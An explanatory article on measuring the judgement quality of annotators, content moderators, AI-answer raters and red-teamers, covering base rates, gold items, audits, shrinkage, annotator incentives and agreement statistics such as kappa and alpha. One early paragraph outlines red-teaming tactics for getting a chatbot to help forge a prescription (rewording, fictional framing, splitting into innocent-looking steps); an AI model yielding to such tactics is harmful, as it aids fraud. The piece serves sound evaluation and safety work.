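# Measuring the quality of judgement in human reviewers and red-teamers

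## What reviewers and red-teamers judge, and why their output is counted

AI developers and platforms that host users' posts pay for a great deal of human judgement. A reviewer is anyone paid to judge items one by one, such as an annotator who labels data, a rater of AI answers, a content moderator, or a person who approves an AI system's proposed actions. A red-teamer deliberately looks for harmful or faulty behaviour in an AI system so that its developers can fix it. An employer can measure how much work these people get through (their throughput) or how good their judgement is. Judgement quality covers how well their decisions match the best available answer, how consistent those decisions are, and how well their stated confidence fits the results. It is much harder to measure than throughput, which takes almost no effort to record, and many of the difficulties in this field start from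 that difference.

### The kinds of work

Reviewers rate AI answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training a chatbot once it has learned to predict text. In a simple version, a reviewer reads a user's question and two answers from the model and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to build a reward model, which predicts how people would score any answer, and then adjust the chatbot until its answers score higher (Coyne, 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*). A careless choice can therefore affect answers to questions that no reviewer saw.

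Labelling is simpler. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which each participant marked the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Developers use such labels to train and test classifiers, programs that sort posts automatically.

A content moderator's work starts when a classifier or a user flags a post. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a report by the British communications regulator Ofcom based partly on talks with six online services, describes what happens next. The post joins a queue, where on some services it stays visible until it is reviewed. A moderator then checks it against the platform's rules and removes it, leaves it up, or, if the case is hard, passes it to a more experienced colleague.

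Red-teamers search for failures instead of working through a queue. One might test a chatbot that should refuse to help forge a prescription, and spend a morning rewording the request, putting it in a short story or splitting it into steps that look innocent. The red-teamer then reports the attempts that worked.

Other reviewers approve or refuse actions proposed by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools. For example, an agent tidying a company's code might ask permission to delete a folder it has classed as unused. The reviewer sees the command and the stated reason, then clicks to approve or refuse. Unlike a wrong label, which can be corrected later, a wrong approval may take effect immediately.

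### Why counting is cheap and checking is not

All of this work leaves a log. TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, describes volume counts as "cheap and easy to create", because they need no extra reviews. Time measures take more engineering but use the same log. Handling time is how long a reviewer takes to decide one item. Response time runs from the report to the decision, and most of it is usually time in the queue. Time to action starts earlier, when the user posts the item.

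A service-level target sets a maximum for one of these times, and the organisation then tracks how many cases meet it. For example, according to Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel*, the company resolved 69% of reports from its Trusted Partners within five days in the second quarter of 2022, and 81% two years later. The median turnaround fell from 1.02 to 0.87 days. The partners benefited from faster handling, but these figures don't measure whether Meta decided the cases correctly.

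Someone has to judge an item again to find out whether the first decision was right. Meta's *Precision*, a page on how the company estimates the share of its removals that were correct, says that staff relabel a sample of posts that Meta has already acted on. Sometimes two people label the same post and a third breaks any tie. Checking one decision can therefore take up to three more judgements, and the people checking make mistakes too.

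The counts an organisation already has can be a poor guide to the quality of its decisions. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* gives an example. In late 2024 Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. Users may have posted more of it, Meta may have caught more of it, or Meta may have started removing innocent posts. The number of appeals stayed level while successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that at least some removals were wrong. But many people whose posts are removed never appeal, and some groups are more inclined to appeal than others, so nobody can calculate the share of wrongful removals from appeals.

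### Three kinds of reference answer

A second judgement helps only if there is a reference answer to score the first one against. There are different kinds of reference answer, and what "good judgement" means depends on which kind is used.

Reviewers sometimes judge questions whose answers anyone with the time and means can verify, such as whether an AI gave the right year for a treaty or whether a folder that an agent wants to delete is in use. Good judgement on these questions means being right, and being more confident when one is more likely to be right. On Coyne's account, the reviewer is then a source of evidence about a fact, so an employer should pick reviewers who know the subject and has reason to believe them even when their answers are surprising.

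In other cases the answer is a ruling, by an expert or under a policy. For example, a platform has to decide whether a joke about a minister breaks its harassment rule, because no laboratory test can settle the question. A good reviewer decides as the rule's owner would, and does so consistently. Coyne calls this model "extension" because the reviewer extends the designers' judgement to cases they have no time for. His main example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned with human ratings in 2022. Its developers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they screened out applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. An expert can turn out to be wrong, because a ruling such as a radiologist's reading of a scan stands in for a fact that a biopsy may later settle. Under a policy, the owner's reading is the standard, even if the policy is foolish.

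The experiment with the 200 posts shows that a detailed written policy can make annotators agree much more often. Röttger and colleagues split 60 annotators into three groups of 20. Members of the group with detailed guidelines agreed with one another on 93.7% of judgements on average, compared with 73.9% in the group asked for their personal feeling. The third group was asked the same question as the guideline group ("Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?") and given a short definition but no guidelines, and its members agreed on only 72.5%. The increase therefore came from the detail in the guidelines, not from the wording of the question. This was one small task, and high agreement shows only that people applied the policy alike, which they would also have done with a bad policy.

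On other questions, informed people reasonably differ, such as which of two letters of condolence is warmer. Coyne argues that reviewers should not be scored against the designers' own answers on these questions, or required to agree, because the purpose is to learn what a range of people think or to let them decide. Röttger and colleagues add that when annotators give their own views, agreement can at best measure how subjective the task is. It cannot be used to grade the annotators, because a sincere minority opinion looks the same in the data as an accidental click.

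"Good judgement" has a more limited meaning in such cases. A reviewer should still read the item and give roughly the same answer if it comes up again. Even very subjective tasks contain some items on which nearly everyone agrees, and a person who often gets those wrong is probably not paying attention. An employer can also replace a question that has no checkable answer, such as "Is this offensive?", with one that a survey can answer, such as "Would most people find this offensive?"

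One item may raise all of these questions together. Of two AI answers, one may be better written but contain a false date, while the other breaks the company's rule on medical advice. Reviewers for InstructGPT were told to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words. He recommends splitting the task into separate dimensions. That seems right for measurement too, since with a single score a reviewer would be marked down equally for a factual error and for a difference in taste.

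### A worked example

The most obvious score can mislead even when every item has a perfect reference answer. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 items are harmful, so the base rate (the share of harmful items) is 1%. Reviewer A passes everything. Reviewer B flags 278 items, of which 80 are harmful and 198 are acceptable.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items flagged | 0 | 80 |
| Harmful items missed | 100 | 20 |
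| Acceptable items wrongly flagged | 0 | 198 |
| Acceptable items passed | 9,900 | 9,702 |
| **Accuracy** (correct decisions ÷ all items) | 99% | 97.8% |
| **Hit rate** (harmful items flagged ÷ all harmful items) | 0% | 80% |
| **False-alarm rate** (acceptable items flagged ÷ all acceptable items) | 0% | 2% |
| **Precision** (harmful items flagged ÷ all items flagged) | undefined | 28.8% |

A is more accurate than B, but A's decisions are the same as if the organisation had employed no reviewer and left every item alone. B has found four fifths of the harmful items. A colleague can also check B's flags before they become final, which means reading 278 items instead of 10,000, and more than one in four of those 278 will be harmful.

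The accuracy figure is misleading because it gives every error the same weight. B makes 218 errors and A makes 100, but B stops 80 more harmful items than A while raising 198 more false alarms. B is therefore the better reviewer whenever missing one harmful item is worse than about two and a half false alarms (198 ÷ 80). With death threats, few people would hesitate to accept that trade, and TSPA likewise advises that it may be worth accepting several wrongful actions to avoid one miss when someone faces imminent physical harm. With mild rudeness on a hobby forum, where a false alarm deletes somebody's legitimate post, leaving everything alone might be the right policy. Someone has to decide how bad each kind of error is, because that can't be calculated from the error counts.

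The base rate also affects the scores when the reviewer's skill stays the same. Precision works out as

base rate × hit rate ÷ (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate).

If 10% of the items in B's queue are harmful, and B's hit rate stays at 80% and false-alarm rate at 2%, B's precision rises from 28.8% to 81.6%. With the same share of harmful items, A's accuracy drops to 90%, below B's 96.2%. Two equally good moderators can therefore have very different precision if they work on different queues.

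Real base rates can be lower than 1%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. A reviewer who approved a random sample of Facebook content without reading it would be about 99.8% accurate for this category. Moderators mostly see flagged posts, where violations should be more common, but accuracy can mislead there in the same way.

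The choice of denominator matters in public reporting too. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) presents the same mistaken removals as less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram and as about one in ten of the company's removals. By the end of June 2026 Meta put its precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so Davy's complaint that it publishes no such estimate no longer holds. These figures combine automatic and human decisions, so they do not measure the moderators' accuracy separately.

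Precision also doesn't measure misses. A reviewer who flagged one blatant item and passed the other 9,999 would have a precision of 100% and a hit rate of 1%. Hit rate is harder to check than precision. A colleague can check B's precision by rereading the 278 flagged items, but checking B's hit rate means looking for 20 harmful items among the 9,722 that B passed, and a random sample of 500 would contain about one of them on average. This is a large part of the case for gold items, which an employer mixes unmarked into the ordinary work and whose reference answers are already fixed.

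### What throughput is good for

Counting is still legitimate, because a harmful item that nobody reads is missed, however skilled the staff. Suppose Reviewer C catches 90% of the harmful items she reads but gets through only 6,000 of the 10,000. If the items come in random order, she will read about 60 harmful ones and catch about 54. Reviewer B has a lower hit rate but catches 80.

Small differences in speed also add up, which is why managers care about them. If a team receives 10,000 items a day but can decide only 9,000, then after ten days 10,000 items are waiting, and a new one waits more than a day. Cutting the average handling time by a tenth, from 60 seconds to 54, lets the team decide 10,000 a day, so the backlog stops growing. This works only if the decisions stay as good at the faster pace, which is far from certain.

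A service can also hire more moderators, which costs money, or choose more carefully which posts to review first. Ofcom notes that if moderators review posts in the order they arrive, a highly harmful post that is attracting millions of viewers waits behind older, comparatively harmless ones. Meta has said it ranks its queue by how likely a post is to break the rules, how fast it is spreading and how severe the harm could be.

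The later a post is removed, the less exposure its removal prevents. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, simulated the spread of illegal posts through a network of about 10,000 accounts. When removal took less than nine hours on average, it cut both the amount of illegal content in circulation and the viewing of it by roughly 95–100% compared with no removal. At an average of one day, it cut the number of people reached by only about 60%, and beyond 46 days it made no real difference to the amount in circulation. The simulation assumed, among other things, that illegal posts are as appealing as others. Data from real posts also suggest that removal often comes too late to prevent most engagement. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, a technical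 report that was not peer-reviewed, followed the Facebook pages of American news publishers and found that posts collected 90% of their likes, comments and shares within 30 hours. Posts that disappeared did so after a median of 21 hours, and the researchers estimated that this prevented only 21% of the engagement those posts would otherwise have had. They could not tell whether Facebook or the publisher had taken a post down.

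Speed matters, but reviewers control only part of the delay. Truong and colleagues measured delay from the moment of posting and estimated averages from 6 days on TikTok to 286 on YouTube. Most platforms report acting within a day of a notification, so much of the delay must occur before anyone flags the post, and targets for handling time can't shorten that part. For the part reviewers control, Truong and colleagues recommend that platforms immediately remove only the obvious cases. Borderline posts would get a thorough review, and the platform could show them to fewer people in the meantime.

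## Checking decisions against known answers and second reviews

An employer can check whether reviewers' decisions are right by planting gold items, whose answers it already knows, or by asking a second person to judge a sample of finished decisions again. Preparing a gold item takes effort, but the same item can then test many reviewers. A second review needs a fresh judgement every time, but it covers the reviewer's actual work.

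### Running a gold-item scheme

Suppose a moderator decides 1,000 items a week and her employer wants 50 of them to have known answers. A random draw from the queue would resemble her ordinary work, but if 1% of the queue is harmful, 50 items a week would include, on average, only one harmful item every two weeks. The employer would probably choose about 25 harmful and 25 acceptable items instead. It would then need to report her hit rate and false-alarm rate separately, because overall accuracy on a half-harmful set doesn't carry over to a queue where nearly everything is acceptable. Making harmful items more common may also change how readily people flag, a familiar worry with the weapon images that airports insert into X-ray scans.

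Next, someone has to establish the correct answers. For a factual question, that means looking the answer up. For a policy question, several experts can decide separately and ask the policy's owner to rule where they differ. Some teams drop the disputed items instead. *BenchPreS* (2026), which tests whether chatbots apply a user's stored preferences only when appropriate, kept only the cases on which three annotators agreed unanimously, and so lost the borderline ones. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) describes a cheaper method, which scores each annotator against the majority vote of the others. This rewards conformity and penalises an expert who notices what her colleagues miss.

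The employer then mixes the gold items into the queue unmarked. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* points out that the items must look exactly like ordinary reviews. This is difficult when moderators normally check a user's history, or when an old case involved an imminent danger that has since passed. Old cases may also differ from what reviewers see now.

Some planted items test only whether the reviewer is paying attention. For *Play Favorites*, a study of AI models that grade other models' answers, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from a trained in-house team at Amazon. They made attention checks by altering answers so that they deserved a low mark on a particular quality, such as completeness. They removed anyone who repeatedly failed the checks and had other annotators redo that person's work. A more experienced team also rated 210 randomly chosen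 answers as a gold set, and the ordinary annotators matched those ratings 91% of the time on average.

An employer can respond to a low score less drastically, by retraining the reviewer or returning a batch for correction. It can also give harder work to people who score well. Some developers have hardly filtered on scores. Coyne recounts that in 2022 Anthropic's researchers chose crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and banned only a few whose data were very poor. This suited their purpose because they mostly let the workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

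### Auditing finished decisions

A second-review audit rechecks a sample of a reviewer's decisions. Reviewer B, in the earlier example, flagged 278 of 10,000 items, so a plain random sample of 500 would contain only about 14 flags. An auditor can sample the flags more heavily and correct for it afterwards. If she rechecks half the flags (139) and 5% of the 9,722 passed items (486), each false alarm she finds counts as 2 and each miss counts as 20. On average she will find 99 false alarms and one miss, which give the correct totals of 198 and 20. But about 36% of the time she will find no misses and wrongly estimate that B caught everything.

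*On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) advises against using error-detection software to choose which decisions to check if the aim is to estimate an error rate, because the sample may be biased. The software is still useful for finding mistakes to correct.

The second reviewer shouldn't see the first decision, since people may go along with a colleague's answer they wouldn't have reached alone. The sample should also mix removed and passed posts, because if it contains only removed posts, the second reviewer knows what the first decided even when the label is hidden. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on whether AI agents handle private information properly, takes a similar precaution with an AI-written comparison of two responses. Annotators submit their own labels and explanation before they see the comparison, and may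 revise them afterwards.

Second reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose both reviewers are right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 9.5% of items, and the second reviewer will be wrong in half of those. If an audit counts every disagreement as the first reviewer's error, it will report nearly twice her true error rate.

When two reviewers disagree, a third can cast the deciding vote or an expert can rule. A statistical model, such as the one Dawid and Skene published in 1979, can also settle disputes by estimating what kinds of mistake each reviewer tends to make and weighting their answers accordingly. Majority voting often does well compared with such models, according to Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, though it can outvote the one person who is right. Whoever settles a dispute should be able to conclude that the policy is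 unclear, without counting the disagreement as an error by either reviewer. This matters more where scores affect pay, because reviewers then have a reason to contest them.

Some errors also do more harm than others. TSPA contrasts wrongly banning a user who has been inactive for years with wrongly banning a major company that depends on the platform every day. It also separates a reviewer's errors from technical ones, such as a bug that stops a correct decision from taking effect. Counting technical errors against the reviewer would be unfair.

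An employer might give 30 penalty points for a missed threat and 1 for a wrongly removed joke. A reviewer who wrongly removed ten jokes would then have 10 points, and one who missed a single threat would have 30. That ranking may well reflect the harm done, but it depends on one item. Harm-weighted scores therefore vary a lot from sample to sample, so they are safer for judging a whole team than for comparing individuals.

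### How far to trust a score

Even unweighted scores are less precise than they look. Suppose a reviewer gets 45 of 50 gold items right. Her score is 90%, and its standard error, which measures how much such a score typically varies by luck, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 50) = 0.042, or about 4 points.

Going roughly two standard errors either way puts her true rate between about 82% and 98%. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues warn that this simple interval works badly for rates near 0 or 1, and recommend an exact calculation, which gives about 78% to 97%. Her employer would need about 860 gold items, or about four months' worth at 50 a week, to estimate her rate to within 2 points either way. Her hit rate is even less certain, because only the harmful items count towards it. With 25 harmful items and a true hit rate of 80%, the standard error is 8 points.

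Rankings on samples like these mostly reflect luck when reviewers are close in ability. If twenty reviewers all have a true accuracy of 90% and each judges 50 gold items, the best will typically get 48 or 49 right and the worst about 41. A manager who didn't know they were equally good might promote the first and retrain the second. A weaker reviewer can also outscore a better one. If their true accuracies are 88% and 92%, this will happen about one time in five on 50 items.

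Small audits also give imprecise estimates of the error rate. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues calculate that if 5% of the decisions in a batch of 1,000 are wrong, auditing 100 decisions gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, and auditing 200 gives a margin of 2.75 points.

An employer that only needs to know whether a batch is good enough can often check fewer items by using acceptance sampling, a method from factory inspection. The employer sets an acceptable error rate, a higher unacceptable one, and the risks it will tolerate of rejecting a good batch or accepting a bad one. In the sequential version, an inspector checks items one at a time and stops once the errors so far justify a decision. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues simulated this on CoNLL-2003, a dataset for recognising names in text, in which 6.4% of sentences contain a labelling error. With limits of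 1% and 3%, the inspector needed to check about 92 sentences on average, whereas estimating the error rate to within one percentage point would take at least 803. The reduction was smaller for a set of film reviews whose error rate of 2% lay between the two limits, where the inspector needed about 460 reviews instead of at least 992. However, acceptance sampling gives only a verdict on the batch and can't be used to rank people.

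Shrinkage makes individual scores more sensible by pulling each one towards the group average, and pulling hardest on those with the least data behind them. The formula is

adjusted score = w × own score + (1 − w) × group average,

where w is the variance of true ability across the group, divided by the sum of that variance and the sampling variance of the person's score. Suppose a team averages 88% on 50 gold items each, and its scores have a standard deviation of 5.5 points. Sampling alone would produce about 4.6, so true ability has a standard deviation of about 3 points (√(5.5² − 4.6²)). The adjusted scores are then as follows.

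| Gold items right | Raw score | w | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 0.08 | 88.9% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 0.30 | 88.6% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 0.30 | 85.6% |
| 475 of 500 | 95% | 0.81 | 93.7% |

The newcomer with a perfect score drops below the veteran with 475 out of 500, which seems right given how few items the newcomer has answered. Shrinkage doesn't change the order of people who have answered the same number of items. It can overrate a bad reviewer until more results come in, and it gives misleading scores if it uses the wrong group's average, for instance when a new team handles quite different material.

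Scores need a separate adjustment for item difficulty. Suppose 95% of reviewers get each easy gold item right and 60% get each hard one right. A reviewer who receives 40 easy and 10 hard items should get about 44 right, so a score of 45 is slightly better than expected. A reviewer who receives 10 easy and 40 hard items should get 33.5, so a score of 38 is much better than expected, even though it is only 76%. The Rasch model, from educational testing, makes this adjustment more formally. It takes the log-odds of a correct answer to be the person's ability minus the item's difficulty, and estimates both from everyone's answers. Both methods need enough people to have answered each item. An item can also look difficult because its official answer is wrong, so items that the best reviewers keep failing are worth checking.

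### Annotators who choose their effort

These calculations treat a reviewer's accuracy as fixed. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, ask what happens when people adjust their effort to the test. In their model, a company pays an annotator to choose between pairs of AI answers. She picks an effort level θ between 0 and 1, which the company can't observe. In one version of the model, she considers an item properly with probability θ and otherwise clicks at random. If attentive people choose answer A with probability p, she chooses it with probability

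θp + (1 − θ)/2.

In another version, the annotator's effort multiplies the difference in quality between the two answers, so a lazy annotator is close to guessing unless one answer is far better.

The company estimates θ by finding the value that makes her answers to n gold items most likely. It pays her a base wage, plus a bonus if the estimate clears a cutoff. She dislikes risk and weighs the money against her effort, and each increase in effort is harder than the last. Ideally the company would dictate the effort level that is best value for money, but in practice it has to set the wage, bonus and cutoff so that she chooses this level herself.

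If her effort were fixed at a level safely above the cutoff, her chance of failing would shrink exponentially as the company added gold items. But a longer test is also more precise, so an annotator who is comfortably above the cutoff becomes almost certain of the bonus and can afford to relax. To keep her working at the level it wants, the company has to move the cutoff closer to that level, and she is then at risk of failing again. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the pass-or-fail result falls only in proportion to

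1/√(n log n),

and that no pass-or-fail scheme that keeps her at this level can guarantee a faster rate.

The derivation is simplest when scores form a bell curve. Let d be the distance between her effort and the cutoff. Trying slightly harder raises her expected bonus by an amount proportional to √n × exp(−nd²/2). She stops where this gain equals the cost of that extra effort, which doesn't depend on n. As n grows, d therefore shrinks roughly as √(log n ÷ n), and the chance of falling below the cutoff shrinks as 1/√(n log n). At this rate, going from 50 gold items to 500 cuts the variance only about fourfold. If her effort stayed fixed, the same change would reduce a one-in-ten chance of failing to about one in 40,000.

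The company could instead pay a bonus that rises with the average gold score. The company's shortfall from the ideal then shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, but Liu and colleagues argue that the company has less control over how much effort people put in.

Liu and colleagues conclude from their model that gold items should have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary items. On an item with a nearly certain answer, an annotator might choose A 98% of the time with full effort and 50% of the time with none. If she would choose A only half the time even with full effort, the company learns nothing about her effort from her answer. Gold items should look ordinary because otherwise annotators can spot them and work hard only on those. Liu and colleagues suggest using between a few tens and a hundred gold items, since annotators can exploit a small set more easily.

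Liu and colleagues use a reward model to find suitable items cheaply. If the model gives a probability of p̂ that people will prefer A, its certainty is 2 × |p̂ − ½|, which runs from 0 for a toss-up to 1. The company selects the items with the highest certainty, which experts can then review. Liu and colleagues tested this on six preference datasets, one of which used ratings from GPT-4 instead of people. In most of the datasets, when they took the tenth of items with the highest certainty, the model's predictions matched the recorded preference on over 90% of them. This is encouraging, but a reward model learns from earlier choices, so it could also assign high certainty to a mistake that many people share.

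They then ran an experiment on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Each of 90 annotators saw nine pairs of AI answers, two of them gold, and picked the safer answer in each. Everyone earned £1, plus 50p for getting both gold items right, and read in the instructions that the bonus depended on an attention check that looked similar to the other questions. Half the annotators got ordinary-looking gold items chosen by the reward model. The other half got instructed attention checks, which were the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select. The table gives average accuracy on the seven other pairs.

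| | Got both gold items right | Got at least one wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking gold items | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that ordinary-looking gold items are better at identifying careful annotators, which is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The two gaps differ by 4 points. The standard error of that difference would be about 5 points if each half of the sample had split evenly between people who passed and people who failed, and generally larger if the split was uneven. Also, someone clicking at random would get both gold items right a quarter of the time.

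One instructed check required people to select a reply that explained how to humiliate a former partner online, although the task was to pick the safer reply, so a careful person who was thinking about safety could fail it. The comparison also doesn't test the theory of effort, because a wider gap between those who pass and those who fail doesn't show that anyone worked harder.

### Hard cases

The seven other pairs in the experiment also had clear answers, because the researchers kept only pairs for which a reward model gave the better answer a probability above 90%. The results therefore show at most that people who pass clear-cut checks do better on other clear-cut items.

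That leaves out much of what an employer means by good judgement. Two attentive reviewers might each get 98% of clear items right, while on hard items one gets 80% right and the other 55%. If a tenth of their work is hard, they would make about 38 and 63 errors per 1,000 items but get the same score on a gold set of clear items. Choosing gold items for certainty makes this more likely, because it excludes the items that would separate the two reviewers.

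A random gold set avoids this selection but can still be easy to score well on. In the Amazon study, annotators matched 91% of the gold ratings and all three gave the same rating 81% of the time, yet their agreement with one another beyond chance was only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Spiliopoulou and colleagues attribute the low figure to ratings heavily skewed towards a few values, which makes chance agreement high. Skewed ratings also make it easier to match the gold answers without distinguishing much between items, just as Reviewer A reached 99% accuracy by passing everything.

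Adding hard items that experts have adjudicated is the obvious fix, but it takes a lot of the experts' time. If a company wants 100 items and three experts spend ten minutes each on every one, that takes 50 hours. If they disagree on a third of the items and discuss each of those for 15 minutes, that adds about 25 hours. The company must also replace items as the policy changes or reviewers learn the answers. A reviewer's score on hard items is also less precise than a score on easy ones. For a reviewer who gets 70% of 50 hard items right, the standard error is 6.5 points. A company could reasonably use clear items to check that individuals are paying attention, and save hard ones for comparing teams or training methods, where it can pool many people's answers.

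Scoring reviewers' reasons could make each hard item more informative, because it can separate a sound judgement from a lucky guess. *PrivacyAlign* requires a written explanation with every annotation. An AI model scores how specific each explanation is, and staff investigate annotators whose explanations it often flags. If they confirm that the work is poor, they discard all of that person's annotations. This should catch people who write nothing useful, but an explanation can be specific and wrong, so for hard policy cases an expert would also have to read the explanations. At two minutes each, reading 50 explanations from each of 100 reviewers would take about 167 hours every round.

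With preferences, there may be no right answer for the experts to find. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content received ratings across the entire scale in one dataset, and proposes asking people the same question twice to find items with no stable answer. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped the annotators' stated preferences, so the reasons people give for a choice may be poor evidence of how they made it.

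A company can still test attention on such items by checking whether people repeat their own answers. If opinion on an item is evenly split, a careful annotator will match an expert's answer only half the time, the same as someone clicking at random, but she might repeat her own answer 90% of the time. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the Prolific study's researchers, analyses such self-consistency checks and finds that they do better than comparison with experts over a wide range of sample sizes, especially when preferences are close to even. They also save the cost of the experts. But they can't detect someone who makes the same mistake twice, so adjudicated items are still needed where a right answer exists.

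### Errors in the gold answers

Experts get gold answers wrong too, and probably most often on hard items. Suppose that a share e of the answers to yes-or-no gold items is wrong, and that a reviewer is right with probability a on every item. Her expected score is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If 6% of the gold answers are wrong, a perfect reviewer scores 94%, and a reviewer who is right 95% of the time scores 89.6%, just under a pass mark of 90%. The problem is worse when the official answer repeats a common misconception, because reviewers who share the misconception are marked correct and those who know the right answer are marked wrong.

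Error rates of this size are common in datasets that researchers treat as reliable. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych cite estimates of 5.8% for ImageNet, a collection of labelled images, and up to 30% for GoEmotions, a collection of texts labelled by emotion. Crowdworkers validated a quarter of the annotations in TACRED, a dataset for extracting relations from text. Its creators then inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Researchers who later inspected the whole dataset put the error rate at 23.9%.

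Sampling error can't explain a difference as large as the one in TACRED, although Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych present it as a warning about small samples. A random sample of 300 with 6.7% errors gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 10%. The first inspectors probably missed errors or applied a different standard, and a bigger sample would not have fixed either problem. To check its gold answers, a company should therefore have new experts decide the items without seeing the existing answers, starting with the items where its best reviewers disagree with the gold answer.

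Few published datasets come with evidence of checking on this scale. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Among those that used human annotators, 52% measured agreement between annotators, 18% estimated an error rate and 9% reported using gold items or similar control questions. About a third reported no quality estimate. Only 18% mentioned training their annotators and 8% mentioned giving them feedback. When papers inspected a sample for errors, the median sample size was 200, and none gave a statistical reason for the size. Klie and colleagues recommend at least 500, which gives a margin of error of about plus or minus 2 percentage points if the true error rate is 5%.

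Overall, the survey rated quality management as excellent in about 25% of the papers, sufficient in 45% and subpar in 30%. One researcher did all the coding and could only count what the papers reported, so some teams may have done more than they wrote down. But the papers came from leading conferences and mostly described popular datasets, so the three researchers suspect that the general standard is lower. The survey provides little evidence about commercial labelling, where companies seldom publish their methods. It also didn't examine whether the datasets with better quality management had fewer errors.

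## Agreement between reviewers as evidence of quality

Unlike using gold items, measuring agreement doesn't require anyone to settle the right answers first. This helps explain why far more papers in the survey by Klie and colleagues reported agreement than an error rate. But reviewers may agree because they share a mistake, or because almost everything in the queue is fine and they rarely say otherwise. Statistics such as kappa correct for this imbalance, but they can't detect a shared mistake.

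### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two reviewers give the same answer. Suppose two moderators judge the same 100 posts, with these results.

| | Second moderator: fine | Second moderator: harmful |
|---|---|---|
| First moderator: fine | 90 | 4 |
| First moderator: harmful | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92 posts. But each of them flagged only 6, and two people who flagged 6% of posts at random, without reading any, would agree 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 88.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, measures how far people get beyond this chance agreement, as a share of the distance they could have gone:

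κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa here is (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. If the moderators had agreed on 46 fine posts and 46 harmful ones, and each had alone flagged 4 of the other 8, raw agreement would still be 92% but kappa would be 0.84. The low kappa of 0.29 reflects a real problem, which is that when one of these moderators flags a post, the other flags it only a third of the time.

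Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement.

The expected disagreement is the chance that two answers drawn at random from all 200 will differ. Since 12 of the 200 are "harmful", that chance is 11.3%. The moderators actually differed on 8% of posts, so alpha is 1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.113, which again comes to about 0.29. Alpha is more useful than kappa when there are many reviewers, when some have skipped items, or when answers lie on a scale and a 1 against a 5 should count as a bigger disagreement than a 4 against a 5. A weighted version of kappa also handles scales, but only for two reviewers.

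A kappa from 100 posts is very imprecise if few of the posts are harmful. The standard error in this example is about 0.18, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from just below zero to about 0.65.

Kappa also depends on the share of harmful items in the queue. Two reviewers who each have Reviewer B's hit rate of 80% and false-alarm rate of 2%, and whose errors are independent, will have a kappa of about 0.22 if 1% of items are harmful and about 0.62 if 10% are. A company that required a kappa of 0.6 from every team would fail these reviewers on the first queue and pass them on the second, though they are equally skilled on both.

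### Two studies where the statistics conflict

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) gives an example in which raw agreement rose but kappa did not. The study used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents deal with customers of a simulated airline and a simulated shop. Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of these conversations, and agreed on whether the agent had followed the company's policy in 65.0% of them. They then met once and decided that a conversation complies if its end result does, even if the agent made a misstep and corrected it on the way. When they independently labelled the conversations again, raw agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa fell slightly, from 0.317 to 0.306.

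The figures imply that chance agreement rose from about 49% to 63%. In the first round, one annotator must have labelled most conversations compliant while the other labelled most of them non-compliant. In the second, both said "compliant" at least 69% of the time, so they would have agreed more often even if they had been guessing at those rates.

Im had also planned to report Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as

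2π(1 − π),

where π is the average share of "yes" answers. As answers become more lopsided, this estimate shrinks towards zero, while the one in kappa grows towards one. AC1 rose from 0.315 to 0.595 between the rounds. For the two moderators with 100 posts it would be 0.91, against a kappa of 0.29. The choice matters much less when answers are balanced. On whether the agent had handled the customer's request correctly, where the final labels split 68 to 52, kappa was 0.686 and AC1 0.685.

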